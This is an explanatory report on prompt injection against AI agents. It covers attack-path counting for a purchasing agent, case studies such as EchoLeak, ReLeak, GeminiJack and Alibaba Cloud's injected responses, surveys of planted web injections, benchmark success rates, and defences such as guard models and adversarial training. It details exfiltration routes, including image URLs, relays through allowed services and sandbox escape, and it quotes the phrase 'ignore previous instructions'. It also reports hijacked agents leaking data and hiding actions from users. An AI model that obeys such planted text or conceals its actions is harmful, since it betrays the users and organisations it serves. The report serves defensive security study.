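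Now the company adds a currency converter that an outside developer runs as an MCP server. The developer writes the tool's description and results, which adds an entry route, and receives whatever the model puts into a call, which adds an outbound channel. There are now 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths to theft and 3 × 3 = 9 to other harm, so a tool that seems only to do arithmetic has raised the total from 14 to 27. If the company wrote and ran the converter itself, and the converter accepted only an amount and two currency codes, the total would stay at 14.

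The company could instead take the email tool away from the original agent and remove the notes field from purchase orders. Ignoring the little data an attacker could encode in an order's quantities, this leaves no outbound channel, so the number of theft paths falls from eight to zero. But both entry routes can still lead to a false order or a skewed recommendation, so four paths to other harm remain.

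## What have real attacks and demonstrations shown?

The 14 paths through the purchasing agent show only what an outsider could do. Security researchers have demonstrated injection on products that companies were already using, which shows that an attack can get past real safeguards but not that criminals use it. Surveys of the public web have found injected text that other people planted, but they can't show whether a company's agent ever acted on it. Confirmed cases of harm to an organisation would be the strongest evidence, but they are by far the rarest.

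### EchoLeak: one email and a trusted way out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats they have access to. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send employees email that it may search. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack that could steal data through Copilot with a single email. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

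*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. Microsoft ran a classifier that was supposed to keep injected instructions away from the model, but it missed the attacker's email, which read like a message to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Copilot's search then returned the email, and its text entered the context window alongside the company's own material.

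Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many ordinary office subjects.

The planted text directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context window, which could include earlier messages and any files Copilot had retrieved. The model then wrote that information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the address as soon as it displayed the answer, which sent the data out of the company.

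Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in certain ways. The browser also followed a content security policy, which listed the sites the page could load images from, and the attacker's site wasn't on it. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one that belonged to Teams would fetch other addresses on request. So the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

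The planted text could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee was unlikely to notice the attack. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Aim Labs published it in June 2025. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

EchoLeak was less novel than its publicity suggested. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta. It added evidence that the attack could work on a major enterprise product with several safeguards switched on. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe it as a chain of bypasses, each defeating a different safeguard.

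### ReLeak: three more ways out

Published accounts disagree about what Microsoft changed after EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft responded by introducing the content security policy, but Ravia's 2025 account lists that policy among the safeguards the attack had already bypassed. Whichever account is right, the general method still worked after Microsoft's response.

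Researchers at the security firm Varonis found SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that let attackers steal data. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the victim had to click a link, which made Copilot search for particular data. A timing flaw let the browser load an image while the answer was still arriving, and the image's address carried the data to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then fetched an address on the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

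On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team published three more attacks on Copilot, none of which needed a click. By then the team belonged to Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the three as a sequel to EchoLeak. The team had used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts.

These attacks also began with an email. Copilot rejected the email's instruction when it was a direct order, but complied when the email presented the same action as a routine business requirement for finishing the user's task. Copilot could then retrieve anything the employee had permission to see. The table, based on Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, shows how the data got out.

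| Outbound channel | How the data left | Microsoft's patch (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Copilot wrote the data into an image's address, and Bing fetched that address | 15 November |
| Generated document | Copilot created a file containing a link with the data, and a Microsoft background service followed the link | 11 November |
| Code sandbox | Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server | 17 September |

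The image channel closely resembles EchoLeak's, but uses Bing where EchoLeak used Teams. (TechRadar names Teams here too.) A content security policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not which servers those servers contact next. If an allowed server fetches any address included in a request, it can pass data to a server that the policy would block.

The document channel bypassed the browser. Microsoft's systems visited the link when they processed files that users had saved to the company's storage services. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced it with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The third channel used the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block.

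Copilot's ability to create files and run code is useful to employees, but each of these features also gave an attacker another way to send data out. An organisation that keeps a list of trusted services therefore needs to know both who owns each service and whether it will contact other addresses on request.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so the image flaw took between 87 and 109 days to fix. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no customers affected by the attacks. The researchers demonstrated each one separately but did not combine them.

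Cato complained that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from that impression. But Microsoft gave the sandbox flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, which suggests that it took the finding seriously. A demonstration only has to succeed once, so neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak shows how often such emails would work.

### Shared documents, public issues and a tampered update

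Attackers can also use routes other than email. GeminiJack, which the security firm Noma Security disclosed in December 2025, affected Google's Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's documents, mail and calendars. An outsider could share a document with an employee and hide instructions in it. When someone at the company later ran an ordinary search that returned the document, the assistant could gather internal data and send it out in the address of an image. Google has since changed the product. The attacker needed only the ability to share a file, which most office software allows by default.

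In May 2025, Invariant Labs published the GitHub demonstration mentioned earlier, in which a bug report hijacked an agent. The agent reached GitHub through an MCP server and had its user's access to public and private projects. The user asked it to look at the open issues in a public project, where anyone can post one. A planted issue led it to read the private projects and copy information from them into a public one. The same tool supplied the untrusted text, the private data and the outbound channel, so a company reviewing its tools one at a time could have approved this one without noticing that it combined all three.

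In a real attack in July 2025, someone got a malicious prompt into an official release of the code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so no customer's systems were harmed. A filter on emails and web pages would not have helped, because the instructions arrived in a product update that users had good reason to trust.

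An attacker may not need to plant text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks that separate research teams reported within about ten days in July 2026, including one that used poisoned memory. Another, reported by Manifold Security, affected Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can act on a user's behalf. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

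Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The confused deputy here is ordinary software, so making the model better at resisting injected instructions would not fix the flaw.

### A supplier that injected its customers' agents

In all the cases above, the attacker was an outsider or a researcher acting as one. But in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, admitted sending such instructions to an agent that was using its service. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs the incident from the company's statement and a developer's forum post.

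The developer's agent was managing cloud services through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, many of its requests began to fail. Some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text asked the agent to send back:

- the computer's login name, the developer's email address for code changes, and the public IP address
- the agent's name and model
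- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools.

None of this was needed to answer the requests. The developer supplied nothing, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had supplied anything. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

The company called the text a security countermeasure. It said that a user's agent had triggered a policy against automated abuse by sending requests at a high rate. It also said that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts, and to use them only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

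This explanation is incomplete, because the developer could get the same text with a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's identifier. The earlier hour of heavy use may have caused his account or computer to be flagged, but nobody has established that. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer checked that the response carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and the company's statement leaves little doubt about where the text came from.

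A certificate proves who sent a message, which is usually what a security team wants to know about a supplier's software, but not that an agent should follow the message's instructions. A customer that had marked Alibaba Cloud's responses as trusted would have given these instructions more weight, even though Alibaba Cloud had no authority over the customer's agent or its private settings.

### How much injected text is on the web?

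Alibaba Cloud was using injection as a defence, and many website owners do the same. Two studies searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to see what injections people have planted.

Google (2026) published the first, *AI threats in the wild*, in April. Its researchers searched the archived pages for known injection phrases, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. These were very common because articles and research papers about injection quote examples of it. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining results included pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to improve a site's search ranking or keep agents away, and some malicious attacks.

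Some of the malicious pages contained commands to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google attributed most of what it found to individual site authors who "seemed to be running experiments or pranks", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But it didn't estimate how common injections were overall, so it is unclear how many pages that increase represents. The study also left out social media.

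For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched about half of an October 2025 web archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from just 285 sites.

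Website operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user contributions. So attackers who slipped text onto somebody else's website were the exception, at least among the injections this search could detect. An agent's exposure also depends on where it browses, since injections were more common on some kinds of site, including shopping and job-listing sites, than on banking sites.

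The researchers then added results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. They sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the rows in the table add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
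| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Most of this text is aimed at the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. A site owner who makes such a program return random numbers may annoy its operator, but isn't stealing from anyone. The 1,521 attempts to improve a reputation matter more to the manufacturer, since a supplier could use the same trick to get its brackets recommended. They include 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, like the CV in David C's example.

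Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts at theft. Nine were aimed at the system prompt and four at other secrets. The researchers counted another 157 as disruption, which included commands such as deleting a database. These could do serious damage if the agent had the right permissions, but none would send data to the attacker.

The planted text also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six of those runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced a page to plain text, which removed signs that its author had hidden the instruction from human readers, such as its placement in a comment in the page's code. Many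 agents simplify pages this way, so a company can reduce its risk a little by preserving some of the structure.

These tasks only involved writing summaries, so no agent could send email or spend money, and the injections were mostly crude. In 99% of cases, the text simply ordered the model to abandon its task. That figure is partly a result of the search method, which used a list of phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and so mostly found injections of that kind. The search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to an employee.

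The survey could also miss injections in other languages or in images, and a careful attacker could show planted text only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl an innocent page. The archive also does not contain private mailboxes or shared documents, where the Copilot attacks and GeminiJack began. Khodayari and colleagues present their counts as a lower bound. The count of 13 attempted thefts is the most likely to be too low, because a thief has more reason to hide than a site owner who wants to drive bots away.

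### Criminal use and losses

There are a few signs of more capable attackers. In a 2026 report cited by Khodayari and colleagues, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks describes disguised injections in its own monitoring data, including some that changed dynamically. The Amazon Q case shows that at least one person was willing to put destructive instructions into software that many developers use. But none of the cases above ended in a confirmed loss to an organisation, and neither of the web surveys measured losses. As of late 2026, there seems to be no reliable figure for victims' losses from injection.

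That may be because successful thefts are still rare. Attackers have older methods that work well, such as tricking employees into giving up their passwords, and an attack like EchoLeak took specialists months to develop. The AI-assisted search that found ReLeak suggests future attacks may take less work to develop.

Some attacks may also stay unknown because victims don't notice them or don't tell anyone. A hijacked agent uses its normal permissions, so the usual signs of a break-in, such as a stolen password or a strange login, are missing. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet, and may not know whether to blame an injection, an ordinary model error or a careless employee.

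Most of the published evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in how serious the attacks seem. Aim Security announced EchoLeak together with a product to prevent such attacks, and security vendors gain customers when a flaw sounds alarming. Microsoft and Google sell the assistants under attack, so they benefit when people believe that nobody has exploited a flaw or that most injections are pranks. The technical findings are easier to trust than either side's account of the danger, because an assistant's maker has little reason to patch a flaw that doesn't exist. A claim that nobody was harmed is harder to check because outsiders can't inspect the company's logs.

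Even full logs might not settle the question, because the purchasing agent's actions after a hijacked bid would look routine. The manufacturer might suspect something only when the supplier's next bid was just below a rival's price, and it could easily attribute that to luck.

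## How often do injections succeed, and how much do training and filters help?

The manufacturer can use controlled tests, but not incident reports, to estimate how likely its agent is to obey a hostile bid. The rate depends heavily on the test. In one benchmark of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker allowed one attempt succeeded less than 5% of the time, while an attacker allowed 100 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

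### What a success rate measures

Many published figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. It has 97 user tasks, which involve an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. To test an attack, researchers pair a user task with an attacker's task, such as transferring money to the attacker's account, and put the planted text into something a tool returns. Software then checks which of the two tasks the agent carried out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injection, report the attack success rate, here as a share of attacked tasks, together with two measures of useful work:

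- Completion under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent finishes the user's task.
- Ordinary completion is the share of tasks the agent finishes when there is no attack.

An agent can carry out both the user's task and the attacker's in one run, as the purchasing agent did when it emailed the contracts and then finished comparing the bids. An agent that gives up as soon as it reads something suspicious carries out neither, so its attack success rate is zero but the buyer gets no recommendation. A vendor's attack success rate therefore means little without figures for how often the agent completes the user's task.

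How often injections succeed also depends on the kind of attack. A fixed attack uses text written before the test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the text to get around a particular defence, or watches what the agent does and revises the text after each failure.

He et al. tested a fixed attack and an automated search on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with no added defence. The fixed attack, an old one that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed on all 420 tasks. The automated search, which could try up to 248 texts per task, succeeded on 28 of 40. The researchers chose those 40 known weak spots from tasks where fixed attacks had already succeeded against a smaller model. Even so, a company that ran only the old attack would have badly overestimated the model's resistance.

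### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*. If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A supplier who sent 100 hostile bids would therefore probably succeed at least once against an agent that resists 99% of attempts.

Figures for Opus 4.5 show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these figures, which come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

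| Attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of an agent's tasks and no chance on the other half. The average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is only 43%, not 63%. Repeated attempts usually succeed on the vulnerable tasks but never on the rest. Rewording a trick that has already failed may also add little.

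An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company therefore can't use a single-attempt rate to predict the results of a year of attacks. It needs a rate measured over about as many attempts as an outsider could make.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the company's pre-release tests, including a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In these scenarios, agents write code, use tools or operate a graphical interface. According to TechFeed, Anthropic helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and US. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated.

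The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a single injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
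| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

Anthropic also tested browser agents in 129 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 without added safeguards succeeded 3.7% of the time. None succeeded with Auto Mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run.

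A result of zero in 129 scenarios does not rule out failures. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss them all about one time in 20. In the browser test without Auto Mode, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%, although it did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. A model's rank on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with different tools.

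Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's old safeguards lowered the Opus 4.5 rate only to 7.6%, while its improved ones lowered it to 1.4% and the Sonnet 4.5 rate to 1.9%.

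Other developers' figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat found that the card didn't separate them by type of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. VentureBeat later compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that the companies differ in what they test and how they report it.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers newer models and doesn't rely on the developers' own testing. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it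 pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, though it also developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia. Gemini's 2.3% may not be comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's table. Both count successes within 15 attacks, but the attacks and scenarios may differ.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates for attackers who talk to the model directly. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of single messages and 24.7% of longer conversations. This is useful evidence that persistence makes attacks more likely to succeed, but an attacker who can only plant text in a document can't hold a conversation with the model.

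### What the contests add

Public contests let hundreds of people look for weaknesses that an automated attacker might miss. Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues report on a 2025 contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Zou gives the attack success rate as 100% in a talk about the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Both figures can be right if the 100% counts agents or goals that somebody eventually broke, instead of single attempts.

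In a later three-week contest focused on indirect injection, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gray Swan reports 8,648 successful attacks, with at least one against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

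Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, co-wrote the paper on this contest with researchers from the UK and US government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The US institute, part of NIST, describes such contests as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in this contest, 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. The contest average includes many weak attempts and excludes hijacks that the user could see, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. No single rate describes the model, and a supplier's chance of success against the purchasing agent could fall outside this range.

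Contest winners often reuse the same few ideas. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from another contest. An attack that got a fake executive approval past an expenses agent had the same basic form as one that made a supply agent order 50 times too much. Successful texts can also work on models they weren't written for, and Zou puts the share that transfers at 15–50%. The tool PIMiner builds on this by keeping a library of attack strategies. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that it succeeded against 42–87% of targets on models it hadn't seen, with as few as ten queries per target. An attacker may therefore need little practice on the manufacturer's own agent.

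### Marking text and ranking its sources

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. In spotlighting, the harness puts delimiters around whatever a tool returns, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. He et al. tested both on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Average attack success fell from 33.3% to 29.1% with spotlighting and to 17.1% with sandwiching.

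Developers can also train a model to rank its sources, putting the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy and built it into GPT-OSS-20B, one of its open-weight models. The same fixed attacks still succeeded against that model 47.3% of the time on average. Newer models may have learned the ranking better. OpenAI published further work on this training in March 2026, according to Shimon Ifrah. Vaughan describes a June study by Kariyappa and Suh in which monitors that needed no extra training cut violations of the ranking by 81–99%.

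Ranking instructions is of limited use when the planted text contains none. Ifrah reports OpenAI's view that detecting a malicious input can be as hard as detecting a lie. This fits the Amazon experiment, in which false statements got past a detector far more often than commands did.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against determined attackers (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). For most of them, the originally reported attack success was near zero. Two were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the rest dealt with injection. The researchers picked an attack suited to each defence. A typical attack program proposed texts, scored how well they worked and used the scores to write better ones.

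Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows the attack success rate for the defences aimed at injection, except one that the researchers scored differently.

| What the defence does | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks untrusted text or repeats the request | Spotlighting, sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
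| Trains the model on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a guard model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a guard model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Compares two runs of the agent | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the marking defences scored as low as 1%. A low score on a fixed test was therefore almost no evidence that a defence could withstand an attacker who adapted to it. More than 500 people tried to beat the defences in a contest the researchers ran. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

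Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they allowed the attacker a great deal of computing power. When they attacked guard models, they also gave the search the guard's confidence score after each try. A bracket supplier would normally know much less. The researchers still recommend guard models as one part of a defence, because these models stop some unsophisticated attacks.

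### Training against attacks that change

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Real protection there came from adversarial training in which a program kept searching for new attacks while the model learned. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to injection by generating strong attacks and training the model on them. Across three adaptive attacks, this cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign. A new training objective cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with the one Meta-SecAlign uses. Performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary work did not noticeably fall.

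Those improvements are large, but they start from very high attack success rates. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and cutting that rate by a factor of 1.5 would still let about two in three succeed.

PIPETTE, published in November 2026, addresses a different problem, that a larger collection of training attacks can produce a weaker agent. He et al. compared two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and produced 4,282. They then trained the model on each collection and tested the results with three attacks it had not been trained on, two of them adaptive.

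They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. Imitation trains it to copy the steps it would take if there were no attack. The table shows how often the most successful of the three attacks worked, out of 40 test tasks. The last column uses attacks that PIPETTE's own program collected.

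| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is large, and the others amount to one or two tasks. The results are good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

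The researchers think the attack programs kept repeating themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, reusing it can earn more reward than looking for another. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can satisfy the measure. The agent then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks but remains vulnerable to others. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also notes that attack programs trained this way tend to produce little variety.

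To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic techniques. Another model then judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6, because its attack program earns an extra reward for new techniques:

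*extra reward = success × (1 − coverage)*

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A reworded version of a known attack has coverage near 1 and receives almost no extra credit.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because PIPETTE's program also collected more attacks than the others (8,299 on Qwen3-4B). He et al. say narrow coverage may not be the only cause, and that they haven't checked the judging model against human ratings.

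The other half of PIPETTE tries to keep the agent useful, because training against attacks can teach an agent to stop whenever data looks suspicious. In one of the imitation runs, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE trains the agent to check each tool result for attempts to redirect it and to check that every planned action serves the user's request.

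It also scores each token the agent produces. The researchers know which text they planted, so they can compute how likely a token would be if the model had been told to ignore that text and if it had been told to obey it. In simplified form, the token's score is *log(P(token | ignore) / P(token | obey))*. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely, so it can discourage the particular steps that serve the attacker without treating the whole run as a failure.

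With both halves of PIPETTE in place, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 61.9% to 65.0% on Qwen3-4B. The next table shows results for the stronger of two adaptive searches, which was allowed up to 248 attempts at each of the 40 tasks.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Completion under attack before | Completion under attack after |
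|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

A stronger attacker would probably do better. The same search beat Meta-SecAlign on only 12.5% of the tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues beat it on 96% of theirs. Part of the difference may come from the small Llama model, which resisted most of He and colleagues' attacks even without a defence. But their attacker also ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters. Although it could learn from the agent's responses, its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, and nobody had designed it to exploit PIPETTE's two checks. So far, these results show only that PIPETTE holds up well against a modest adaptive attacker.

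Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, instead of how many attacks succeeded. It also suggests asking how the agent performed against hundreds of attempts and how often it still finished its job.

Other researchers no longer rely on the model to resist injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since 2024 towards enforcing security outside the model.

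### A filter on the supplier inbox

A guard model is the easiest defence to add to an existing agent because the main model doesn't need to change. How much it disrupts the agent's work depends on what the company does with flagged text. In He and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard led the agent to discard the whole tool result, including the data the user needed. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B under a fixed attack that imitates the model's role markers.

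| Defence | Attack success | Completion under attack | Ordinary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 16.2% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every hijack, but the agent finished only half as many user tasks as it did with no defence. An attacker could still stop the work without being able to steal anything. For example, if the purchasing agent fetched all the bracket bids in one tool result, one hostile bid could make the harness throw out the competitors' bids too. PromptGuard was less effective against another fixed attack, which succeeded 31.2% of the time with it and 41.9% without it.

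The manufacturer could screen each message separately and have a person review the flagged ones. At 400 messages a week, the agent reads 20,800 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, and that the filter flags 95% of hostile messages and 1% of ordinary ones.

| | Hostile messages | Ordinary messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19.8 | 207.8 | 227.6 |
| Let through | 1.0 | 20,571.4 | 20,572.4 |
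| Total | 20.8 | 20,779.2 | 20,800 |

The filter stops about 20 of 21 attacks and raises about 208 false alarms a year. Only about 1 flagged message in 12 is hostile, because ordinary messages are much more common than attacks. Four false alarms a week is manageable if the buyer reads the flagged messages. If the company deletes them automatically, it loses about 208 legitimate messages a year, which could include the best bids.

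The one hostile message that gets through may still fail, since the model might ignore it. But the filter's 95% success rate depends on attackers not adapting. If they all prepared their messages as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues did against three of the guard models, the filter might stop only about 2 of the 21. The company can make this preparation harder by never telling a sender that the filter rejected a message, because an attacker could use that reply to improve the next attempt.

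## Which designs limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

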